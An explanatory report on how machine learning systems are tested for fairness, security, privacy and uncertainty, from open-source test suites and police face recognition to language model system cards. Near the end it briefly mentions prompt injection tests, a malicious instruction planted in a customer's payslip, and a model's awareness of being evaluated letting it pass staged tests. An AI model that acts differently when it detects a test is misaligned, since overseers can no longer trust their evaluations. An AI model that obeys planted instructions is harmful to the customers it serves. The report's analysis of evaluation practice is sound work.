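The labellers could also have missed some fairness tests. They might, for example, have used the label "correctness" for a test that checked speech recognition accuracy separately for men and women. But they had a fairness category in mind from the start, so this seems less likely than labelling a test "fairness" when it checked something else.

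### Security without an attack on the model

The "security and privacy" label has a similar problem. In Paperless-ng, it covers tests of encryption, user sessions, access to data, and the handling of spam and phishing emails. In Apollo, it covers tests checking that users can fetch only the data meant for a particular channel, and that encrypted data is the same at both ends of a connection.

For software that stores people's scanned letters, these tests may well matter more than any test of the model. But they check ordinary software security, not resistance to attacks on the model.

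Openja and colleagues assigned the security and privacy tests to data collection, data cleaning and other stages where there may be no model, and none to training, evaluation or deployment. A membership inference test needs a trained model to attack, so probably none of these tests checked what a trained model reveals about its training data.

Two other labels sound closer to an attack. The first, "adversarial perturbation", means a change to an input designed to cause a wrong answer. However, its examples include invalid input, random input and noise in NuPIC, which test robustness rather than resistance to an attacker.

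The second is "data poisoning". Openja and colleagues define it as a malicious attack on training data, but their examples are about coping with errors in the data. They report this property in at least 90% of the projects, probably because nearly every project checks for bad data, whatever the cause. Tests for deliberate attacks are unlikely to be that common, since only 5.1% of the 157 agent projects in the previous section had tests for adversarial attacks.

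Uncertainty tests made up 1.9% of tests in vision and 0.3% in application platforms, and the researchers found none in language or recommendation. Their examples are Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines evidence from several sources, and the information filter, which estimates quantities such as a car's position from noisy measurements. A test can confirm that such code calculates correctly without checking whether the resulting confidence is justified, and none of the examples involves calibration.

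The labels tend to make testing of all four properties look more common than it is, except perhaps for ordinary software security, which the 11 projects test to some extent.

### Figures that don't fit together

Openja and colleagues also compare domains. They report that fairness accounts for 6% of tests in recommendation, and they give two figures for vision, 3.9% in one place and 5% in another. Security and privacy account for 2% of tests in vision and either 0.5% or 1% in language. Other writers could easily quote these figures as facts about whole industries.

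The 6% can't be an average of the project figures. The study has two recommendation projects, LightFM with 3.8% and Qlib with none reported, so no average of the two can be higher than 3.8%. The 2% for fairness in language systems can't be an average either, since the only language project with any fairness tests is DeepSpeech, at 1.2%. The domain percentages must come from another calculation or another set of data.

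Even the 3.8% represents only about two of LightFM's 55 sampled test cases, and one more would raise it to about 5.5%. LightFM is also the only real recommender in the group. Qlib helps investors predict markets and manage portfolios, which is very different from suggesting clothes to shoppers. The "recommendation" figure therefore depends on about two tests in one project, and the researchers don't describe what those tests check.

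The paper mostly refers to 11 projects but sometimes to nine, and it gives the number of properties as 17 in some places and 16 in others. An earlier version of the study, Openja's master's thesis *An Empirical Study of Testing and Release Practices* (2021), may explain some of these conflicts. The thesis examined nine projects and reported 20 properties and 11 types of test.

Some results also seem to come from the older set of projects. The later paper reports regression tests in three projects, or 33%, but three out of 11 is 27%. One table entry gives the share of projects as both 0.09 and 11%, which are one in 11 and one in nine. Some code examples come from AutoKeras and Ray, which aren't among the 11 projects.

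This doesn't affect the broad finding that correctness tests are far more common than fairness tests, because the difference is too large, but it makes comparisons such as 6% against 3.9% worthless. The researchers published their data, so somebody could recount the tests under narrower definitions that require a fairness test to compare people and a security test to include an attacker.

### Most deep learning projects may have no unit tests

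Openja and colleagues considered only projects with at least five test files. A much larger sample helps show how typical such projects are. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy: An Empirical Study on Unit Testing in Open-source Deep Learning Projects*, examined 9,129 GitHub projects that were released after 2017 and used Google's TensorFlow library. The projects came from Papers With Code, a site that links research papers to their code.

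Of the projects studied, 2,878 (32%) had unit tests. In a closer look at 363 of these, 56% had tests connected to fewer than 30% of their files, and only 5% had tests connected to more than 90%.

Even 32% may be too high, because the researchers counted a project as tested if "test" appeared in the name or path of a Python file. In machine learning, a file called "test.py" often just runs a finished model on test data and prints its accuracy. The list of testing tools gives some reason to suspect that many of the counted files were of this kind. The most common "testing framework" was NumPy, a general library for calculations, which 78% of these projects used. Only 15% used unittest, Python's standard testing tool, and 10% used pytest, a popular alternative.

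TensorFlow has its own testing tools, and 65% of the projects used TensorFlow in their test files. But many scripts import TensorFlow just to run a model. At most 864 of all 9,129 projects, or 9%, used a tool whose sole purpose is testing. The true share of projects with unit tests is probably between 9% and 32%.

Wang, Yu and colleagues also sorted almost 7,000 test files by what they checked. A file could belong to more than one category.

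| What the tests checked | Share of test files |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs, such as the shape of a result | 50% |
| Whether the code reports errors correctly | 18% |
| Performance metrics | 15% |
| Settings | 8% |
| Internal variables | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

The categories don't include fairness, security, privacy or uncertainty, but some files may still have tested them. A test of the demographic parity difference would probably fall under "metrics", and a test of password checks under "other". The researchers sorted the files with a program that matched names in the code to a prepared list, and it was right about 89% of the time in the samples they checked. It would have needed different lists to find the four properties.

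More than 70% of the unit tests covered either neural network layers or utility functions, such as code for loading data. A typical test creates a small layer, passes numbers through it and checks that the output has the right dimensions. Tests like this can catch a fault before anyone spends days training a model, but they don't check how a trained model treats people.

The sample is also mostly research code, written by people who may never have planned to release a product. Some might report a careful fairness evaluation in their paper without adding a test file to the project. Others work in notebooks, documents that mix code with results, which are harder to test automatically. Companies that sell software probably test it more thoroughly, though the study gives no estimate for them. The study does suggest that Openja and colleagues' 11 projects are better tested than most public code.

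### Sixty-two fairness tools

Developers can test fairness with existing tools instead of writing the calculations themselves. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, collected 62 free tools that help people find or reduce bias. They started with 10 from an earlier study and searched GitHub for others, taking the top 10 results for each search term.

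Thirty of the tools only detect bias, and 32 can also reduce it. Most handle fairly simple prediction tasks. Fifty-two support classification, such as approving or refusing a loan, and 34 support regression, such as predicting income. Only 10 support language models or other language software, and Mim and colleagues also found little support for vision models.

Only 32% of the tools, or about 20, had any code changes in the past year, and the researchers classified the rest as inactive. An unmaintained tool may stop working when the libraries it uses change. But a small tool that calculates a fixed formula, such as the equal opportunity difference, might not need an update.

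A quarter of the active tools offer guidance instead of running tests. Deon, for example, gives a team a checklist of ethical questions to discuss. A team could complete the checklist and still not know whether its loan model rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another.

Neither the number of tools nor the number that are active shows how many projects use them, since a tool can be updated often and have almost no users. To measure use, someone could search public projects for code that imports one of the 62 tools, then check whether that code runs automatically after changes or was only part of a single experiment. This search would miss teams that compare groups with a few lines of their own code.

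### Comparing papers with tests

The percentage of papers about a property and the percentage of test cases that check it measure different things. In 2019, 12% of testing papers were about fairness, while at most about 1.7% of the test cases in the 11 projects were. A project may need hundreds of small tests to check that its functions work, while a single test can compare a model's approval rates for every group.

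Suppose the bank has 499 correctness tests and the one fairness test from the previous section. Only 0.2% of its tests cover fairness, but the bank checks fairness after every retraining. Another bank could have 50 fairness tests that all check whether a function divides two numbers correctly, and never run any of them on its real model. The second bank would look far better if we compared only the percentage of tests that cover fairness.

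The share of projects with at least one real test of a property is a more useful number. Seven of the 11 projects have a test labeled as fairness, and five have one labeled as security or privacy. If only comparisons between groups of people count as fairness tests, the number of projects with one could be from zero to seven, and is probably near the bottom of that range.

Even finding no fairness test in any of the 11 projects would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 24% of similar projects had one, a random sample of 11 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. For the two recommendation projects, the equivalent figure is 78%, so finding no fairness test in either would be compatible with most recommenders having one. The 11 projects aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

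A missing test matters less when the property doesn't apply to the project. DeepChem models molecules, so it doesn't need tests for racial fairness, and a model trained on public chemical data may have no personal records to leak. Missing fairness tests are more worrying in DeepSpeech and Mycroft, because speech recognition can work better for some accents than others. Between the two projects, the researchers applied the fairness label only to tests in DeepSpeech, and their explanation concerns the structure of a neural network rather than the people speaking.

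The comparison is weak evidence that engineers ignore research. Much of the fairness research appeared after 2019, and a method may take years to become a dependable tool. Some teams may also have used published methods outside their test files. The evidence supports the narrower claim that automated tests in popular public projects mostly check whether code works as intended, and rarely check how the trained model treats different people or how well it withstands an attack.

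In a better study, researchers would include only projects whose results affect people and answer a yes-or-no question about each property. For fairness, they could check whether any test compares a trained model's results between groups. If about 10% of these projects had such a test, researchers would need a sample of around 140 to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Openja and colleagues had almost exactly that many projects before they filtered by programming language.

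## What is tested in vision systems?

Few if any of the tests in the open-source vision projects compared groups of people. Face recognition testing is much better documented in public, because government laboratories test commercial systems and report errors by sex, age, and ethnicity or country of birth. Less is public about tests of medical imaging and self-driving cars, especially tests of fairness.

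### False positives and false negatives

Face recognition software converts each photo into a list of numbers and gives any two photos a similarity score. Two photos count as a match if their score is above a threshold that the system's owner chooses. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more false negatives.

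The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photos of people they have detained. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, along with about 180,000 custody photos split equally between men and women from three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photo wasn't.

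With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But when the suspect isn't in the database, a search without a threshold still returns candidates, all of them wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of searches for someone outside the database that returned at least one candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
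|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The average for Black volunteers combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The test had only 60 Black women, so the 95% interval for their rate runs from about 5% to 15%, but even a rate of 5% would leave a large gap.

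A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false positives in the test, but the software then missed 13% of Black volunteers, 9% of white volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers. At 0.8, it missed about 1% of each group. Police therefore have to weigh false positives, which can draw innocent people into an investigation, against false negatives, which may leave crimes unsolved.

### From the laboratory to police searches

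False positives mainly threaten people whose photos are in the database, since the system can wrongly return them as candidates. The laboratory estimated who these wrong candidates would be if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates but made up 1% of the arrests, while White men would be 29% but made up 69% of the arrests. The real database probably has a much smaller share of Black women than the test database, which would lower the 9%.

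The real database is also roughly 100 times as large as the one in the test. Police can search about 19 million photos, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. Each extra photo is another chance of a false match. If every photo adds the same chance, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 20%.

The Home Office said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, and that it favours some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, the "limited set of circumstances" probably includes any search for a suspect who isn't in the database.

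The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023 and published it in December 2025. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, reported that the bias had been known for more than a year and that police forces had successfully lobbied to reverse a measure against it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. DESIblitz quoted the police lead for the database as saying that the forces had returned to the original threshold to protect the public.

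The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before publication. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. So a detailed fairness test of a system in national use existed for a time without any public record.

In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec replied that the police were using version 5.5 of its software when 5.9 was available, and that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm and said police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups.

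The laboratory tested only the software, whereas the Home Office relies on trained officers to reject wrong matches. Police inspectors examined that step in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that some investigators didn't know a match is only a lead, not evidence. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, but that figure doesn't show how many of the matches were right.

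### A fairness verdict based on seven false alerts

Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photos on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers who each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 photos.

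At a threshold of 55 (Corsight's scale differs from Cognitec's), the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks and gave seven false alerts. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so the laboratory considered the software equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50, the software gave 21 false alerts and the differences were significant, so the laboratory considered it not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000.

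The "equitable" verdict at 55 is weak evidence of fairness. Only three people triggered the seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. A test with so few errors could easily miss a large gap, so "unresolved" would be a better description.

The small number of false alerts still benefits passers-by. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects about one false alert per 5,700 people, or about six in the crowd of 35,000 that passed the cameras on one of the filming days.

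### NIST's measurements

NIST has tested hundreds of face recognition systems for demographic differences since 2019. Developers submit their software voluntarily. NIST runs it on photos it keeps private, so developers can't easily tune a system to the test.

To measure false positives, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each system's threshold so that the system wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. NIST then calculates the false positive rate for each of 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It compares people only with others in their own group, who tend to look more alike than two random strangers.

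The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results from March 2025. The top system's false positive rate was roughly 1 in 50 for West African women over 65 and 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference before rounding.

That ratio overstates the typical gap because it compares extreme groups, and estimates for narrow groups are noisy. Averages over broader groups are more informative. Among the top ten systems, the false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

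Some of the gap may come from labeling errors in the data. If a visa photo has the wrong name on it, a correct match looks like a false positive, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that racial gaps are about a factor of 1.5 in practice. This was a personal communication from a vendor, which is much weaker evidence than NIST's tests.

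Large differences between groups were still visible in June 2026. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), shows that one system's false positive rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on their region of birth.

False negative rates vary much less between groups than false positive rates do. False negatives depend strongly on the photo, and poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person can cause them. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, so better cameras alone won't eliminate the difference.

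None of these tests uses typical surveillance footage. In March 2026, the best system for comparing mugshots missed about 1 match in 500. It missed about 1 in 30 when comparing visa photos with kiosk pictures, and a blurred security camera image can be far harder to match. The Federation cites some evidence that group differences grow as the task gets harder, but researchers don't have large collections of difficult photos with known identities and demographic labels.

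### Spoofing, privacy and confidence scores

NIST also tests security. In a spoofing attack, someone tries to pass as another person, for example by showing the camera a photo of them. In a morphing attack, someone blends two faces into one passport photo so that both people can use the passport. Grother notes that software that looks for morphs in a single photo works poorly on morphing methods that are new to it. Comparing the suspicious photo with a live one works more generally, but the person must be present, as at a border.

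Uncertainty gets less attention. Systems may report a confidence level with each match, but the Federation warns that this level may not equal the probability that the match is right. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when it recommended 99% for police work.

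The same score can also mean different things for different groups. Suppose police search a database for 1,000 Black women, 100 of whom are in it, using a system with the error rates from the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.8. About 99 searches would find the right woman, and about 89 of the other 900 would return a wrong one, so only about 53% of matches would be right. For white men, almost every match would be right. A calibration test for each group would reveal this difference, but neither of the laboratory's reports includes one.

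Privacy is missing from both reports and from Grother's list of NIST's face benchmarks. However, the British inspectors found that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted, which a routine deletion test could have caught.

### Medical images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of each AI medical device it clears. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the summaries for 692 devices, most of them for radiology. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the study, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. Even fewer summaries probably gave separate results by race, since those would normally also report the participants' race.

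A summary may leave out tests that the manufacturer ran and the FDA saw. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers include a model card and report performance for subgroups such as sex, age and race. The draft also covers uncertainty in the results and security threats such as poisoned training data. But FDA guidance is not legally binding.

Fairness is also harder to measure in tumour detection than in face analysis. A test for missed tumours can use only patients who have a tumour, and doctors may need a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. If 300 patients in a study have a tumour and 30 of them are Black, a detection rate of 90% for Black patients has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

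### Driving

A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians in fog, snow and glare, but test drivers may rarely encounter these conditions, so researchers add simulated versions to existing recordings. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong et al., 2023) applied 27 kinds of corruption to camera and laser-sensor data. Simulated fog is cheap and repeatable, but a detector that copes with it may still fail in real fog.

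Deliberate attacks need a different test. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their sign classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames. They tested only the classifier, whereas a complete car may also use maps and several sensors.

A calibration test of a car's pedestrian detector doesn't measure the most dangerous failure, missing a pedestrian, because the software gives no confidence score to a pedestrian it doesn't detect. The developer also needs to count missed pedestrians.

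Operators' public data mostly describe how the whole car behaves. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. These comparisons are better evidence of overall safety than a detector's score, but they are weak evidence about fairness. Even if the cameras missed children more often than adults, laser sensors might prevent most of the resulting crashes, and the rest could be too rare to show a pattern.

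### Research benchmarks and practical tests

Many corruption tests follow ImageNet-C, a benchmark Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It damages ordinary photos in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and snow, each at five strengths. Benchmarks for adversarial images usually let an attacker change every pixel by a tiny amount. Such changes are a poor model of someone holding a photo up to a passport gate, and NIST's spoofing tests are closer to the attacks a border agency faces.

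Comparing results across demographic groups is probably the research idea that has moved furthest into practice. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, an influential paper on software that guesses gender from a face, found much worse results for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. The following year, NIST published its first large report on demographic effects in face recognition. NIST now also tests software that estimates age. Group differences are shrinking among the newest of these algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

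Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (2025) extends fairness testing to other tasks, such as finding people in a picture. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and regions, all of whom gave consent and can withdraw it. Participants described their own characteristics, so nobody had to guess their race from a photo. But 1,981 people are too few for precise results on narrow groups.

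### Why fairness tests are strongest for faces

NIST's photos are labeled with each person's age, sex and country of birth. Country of birth is an imperfect proxy for race, but hospital images often lack any such label, and pedestrians in street video almost never have one.

Face recognition also has a simple measure of error, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. Error is harder to measure for medical scans, because experts can disagree about them, and for driving systems, because a tester has to decide how to weigh different mistakes. For example, missing a pedestrian 100 metres away may matter much less than missing one at 10 metres.

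NIST, a public agency that doesn't sell face recognition, also tests developers' systems for free. It can't force companies to take part, and a police force can use an older version of a system even if a newer one tested well.

A public tester could do something similar for pedestrian detection by filming labelled volunteers in the street. London's Metropolitan Police collected photos and video of 401 people for a single test in 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory has since reused them to test Cognitec's and Corsight's software.

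## What is tested in language models and the agents built on them?

Unlike face recognition software, a language model writes free text on almost any subject. If the bank adds a chatbot to its website, one customer might ask which loan is cheapest, and another might complain about a refusal or paste in a payslip. Nobody has a list of right answers for most of these messages. The public learns about tests of these systems from developers' release reports, outside researchers and, for agents, test files in public code.

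### HELM and the end of the single table

In 2022 researchers at Stanford University built a benchmark, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), to compare many language models in the same way. They ran 30 models on 16 core tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news. HELM measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. In one fairness test, similar to the flip test, the researchers rewrote inputs in African American English, or swapped gendered words and names, and checked how far accuracy fell.

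HELM's main table included fairness and uncertainty but not privacy or deliberate attacks, although a separate test measured how much copyrighted text the models repeated.

HELM's maintainers later split the work into separate leaderboards for capabilities and safety. Other groups run their own rankings, including LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. No single leaderboard has clearly replaced HELM. Someone who wants to know a current model's accuracy, calibration and fairness usually has to combine sources that may have tested different versions of it under different settings.

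### 186 release reports, scored from 0 to 3

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these scattered sources report. It covered release reports for 186 models, dating from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Third parties produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and the other 20 were developers' reports that also covered competitors' models.

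The researchers looked for seven dimensions. Two concern fairness: bias, which here means stereotypes and harmful associations in what a model writes, and performance disparity, which means giving some groups worse results than others. Privacy includes memorised data and membership inference. The remaining four are sensitive content (such as hate speech), environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each dimension got a score:

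- 0 if the source reported no evaluation.
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- 2 for a concrete result without enough about the method, such as a bare percentage on a named benchmark.
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64, but these averages are hard to compare. A release report entered the dataset because a developer had released a model, and it got a zero for every dimension it left out. A third-party paper entered because the researchers had searched for papers on one of the dimensions. If a paper that tested only bias had received zeros for the other six, its average could have been at most 3/7, or 0.43. An average of 2.64 is therefore plausible only if third parties were scored on the dimensions they had chosen to test. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed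 third-party papers, and reviewers expect a methods section.

The same gap appeared on all seven dimensions in a regression, with third parties having about 9 to 106 times the odds of a higher score, depending on the dimension. But a regression can't correct for how the sources got into the dataset. The safer conclusion is that third parties who test a model for bias usually explain how they did it, while a typical release report includes little or no information on most of the seven dimensions.

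Even 0.77 looks too high for release reports alone. The average of the published quarterly scores, weighted by number of models, is about 0.56. The higher figure probably includes results that developers published later.

Developers differ a lot. The table shows average scores for seven of them.

| Developer | Bias | Performance disparity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
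| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 |

Google has the highest privacy score of the 16 developers that Reuel and colleagues compare in detail, but its score is still closer to the score for a vague mention than to the score for a concrete result. Anthropic scores 0.11, which is what a developer would get if one of nine reports mentioned privacy vaguely and the other eight didn't mention it.

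### Bias reporting fell, and privacy reporting was always thin

Quarterly averages jump around because some quarters have only a few models. Grouping the earlier quarters by year gives a steadier picture.

| Release date | Models | Bias | Performance disparity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
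| January–March 2025 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Of the three dimensions, only bias shows a clear decline from 2022 to mid-2025. Performance disparity has no obvious trend after 2022, and the full-year privacy score never exceeded a third of a point. The privacy score for the second quarter of 2025 was exactly zero because none of the 22 release reports mentioned a privacy evaluation, even vaguely. The bias score that quarter was higher than in the third quarter of 2024, when it was 0.23.

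The recovery in the third quarter of 2025 is weak evidence that practice changed. It is based on 11 models whose privacy scores total only seven points, and three reports could account for all seven. The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter, so the average can rise because a developer that reports little released no models that quarter.

Following one developer over time avoids that problem. Meta described its bias tests well for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

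All these scores measure reporting, not the soundness of the tests. A developer could earn a 3 by thoroughly describing a poor bias benchmark, while one that ran excellent tests but kept them private would get a 0. The study leaves out security and uncertainty. It also excludes joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons.

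### What ten developers said

In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One person at a company said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate it is "something we downplay". They also said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic language because it fits their existing view of reputational risk. That matches the scores, in which sensitive content was on average the most consistently reported dimension.

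Some interviewees instead blamed a lack of good methods. One argued that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because outside researchers publish detailed bias evaluations of the same companies' models. The tests may be imperfect, but developers could run them too.

Reuel and colleagues also attribute thin privacy reporting to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is more convincing for outsiders than for developers, who, unlike most outsiders, know what was in the training data and can plant canaries before training. This still takes work for a very large model, and ten interviews can't show how much of the gap in reporting comes from difficulty and how much from choice.

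### What the 2026 system cards test

Reuel and colleagues' scores stop in September 2025, but at least one large developer still publishes bias tests in its newer system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has about two pages each on political bias, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. A question in its style might say that a grandfather and his grandson both asked for help with the bank's app, and then ask which of them was bad with technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A second version adds a fact that settles the question, sometimes against the stereotype. Testers need both versions because a model that always answers "not enough information" would get a perfect score on the first version alone.

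BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, but not whether the bank's chatbot gives equally good advice to everyone. To test that, the bank could write the same loan question in standard English, a regional dialect and a learner's English, then have experts grade the answers without seeing the questions. Reuel and colleagues would count this as a test of performance disparity, a category in which Anthropic's average score is about half its score for bias.

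Political bias and election integrity also differ from group fairness. They matter for a public chatbot, but a model can treat political parties evenly and still give worse answers to older customers.

An earlier Anthropic card reports prompt injection results on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, then tests against adaptive attackers, with separate results for different uses such as coding. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also covers prompt injection, along with malicious use of coding and computer-use agents.

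A lot of the "cyber" evaluation in these cards measures how well a model can attack other people's software. The Sonnet 5 card has about six pages on benchmarks such as ExploitBench and CyberGym, which test how well the model can find and exploit weaknesses. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company has released. These capabilities are not evidence that the models resist attack, because a model that is very good at breaking into a bank's computers could still obey a malicious instruction in a customer's payslip.

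Tests of safeguards against misuse count as security under NIST's classification. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. It also reports that the models perform much like earlier ones on bias and integrity. If a developer published only that comparison, Reuel and colleagues would probably score it 1, because it doesn't show readers how well the models perform.

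OpenAI also summarises many results as comparisons. According to its safety overview, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is better both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones. Improvement on both is better evidence than improvement on one, because a model can easily look safer by refusing more. But readers still need the absolute rates to decide whether the new model is safe enough.

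OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and gave the model's awareness of being evaluated as one reason for caution. The passage is about alignment, but security tests have the same problem. If a model can tell a staged injection from a real one, it may resist the staged one only because it looks like a test.

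### Getting a confidence out of free text

The loan model gives every applicant a probability, which a tester can compare with what happened. A chatbot just writes "Your rate will be 4.5%". To test its calibration, someone first has to get a confidence out of it, and there are several ways to do that:

1. Turn the question into a multiple-choice one and read the probability that the model gives to each option. This is cheap, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and customers don't ask multiple-choice questions.
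2. Ask the model to state a percentage with its answer. This works with any chatbot, although the percentage is just more text that the model has learned to write.
3. Ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 answers give a rate of 4.5%, the confidence is 70%.

A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. If it has learned an outdated interest rate, it may give that rate ten times out of ten, which would count as 100% confidence. The tester also has to recognise that "4.5%" and "four and a half per cent" are the same answer, and matching longer answers usually takes a person or a second model.

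Once each answer has a confidence score and has been marked right or wrong, the tester can calculate the expected calibration error as before. Marking the answers takes the most work. A paragraph of loan advice may contain five claims, four of them right, so the tester has to decide whether to mark the whole paragraph or each claim. A single confidence score for the paragraph won't show a customer which claim to check.

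### How scoring can reward guessing

A chatbot can also express uncertainty by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Whether this helps its score depends on how the test grades "I don't know".

Two hypothetical chatbots each get 1,000 factual questions. The first answers all of them, 600 correctly. The second answers 650 and declines the other 350.

| | Always answers | Sometimes declines |
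|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 560 |
| Wrong | 400 | 90 |
| Declined | 0 | 350 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 56% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 40% | 14% |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | 200 | 470 |

The first chatbot scores four points higher on accuracy but gives customers over four times as many wrong answers. Most people would prefer the second for loan advice. Deducting only 0.13 of a point for each wrong answer is enough to put the second chatbot ahead.

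Scoring models only on accuracy rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A developer who picks the version with the highest accuracy will tend to pick the better guesser.

A tester can choose the penalty so that answering pays only above a certain confidence. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be:

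t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or three points. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. The chatbot that always answers would score 600 − 1,200 = −600, and the other would score 560 − 270 = 290. The tester should state the penalty in the prompt, because whether it makes sense to guess depends on it.

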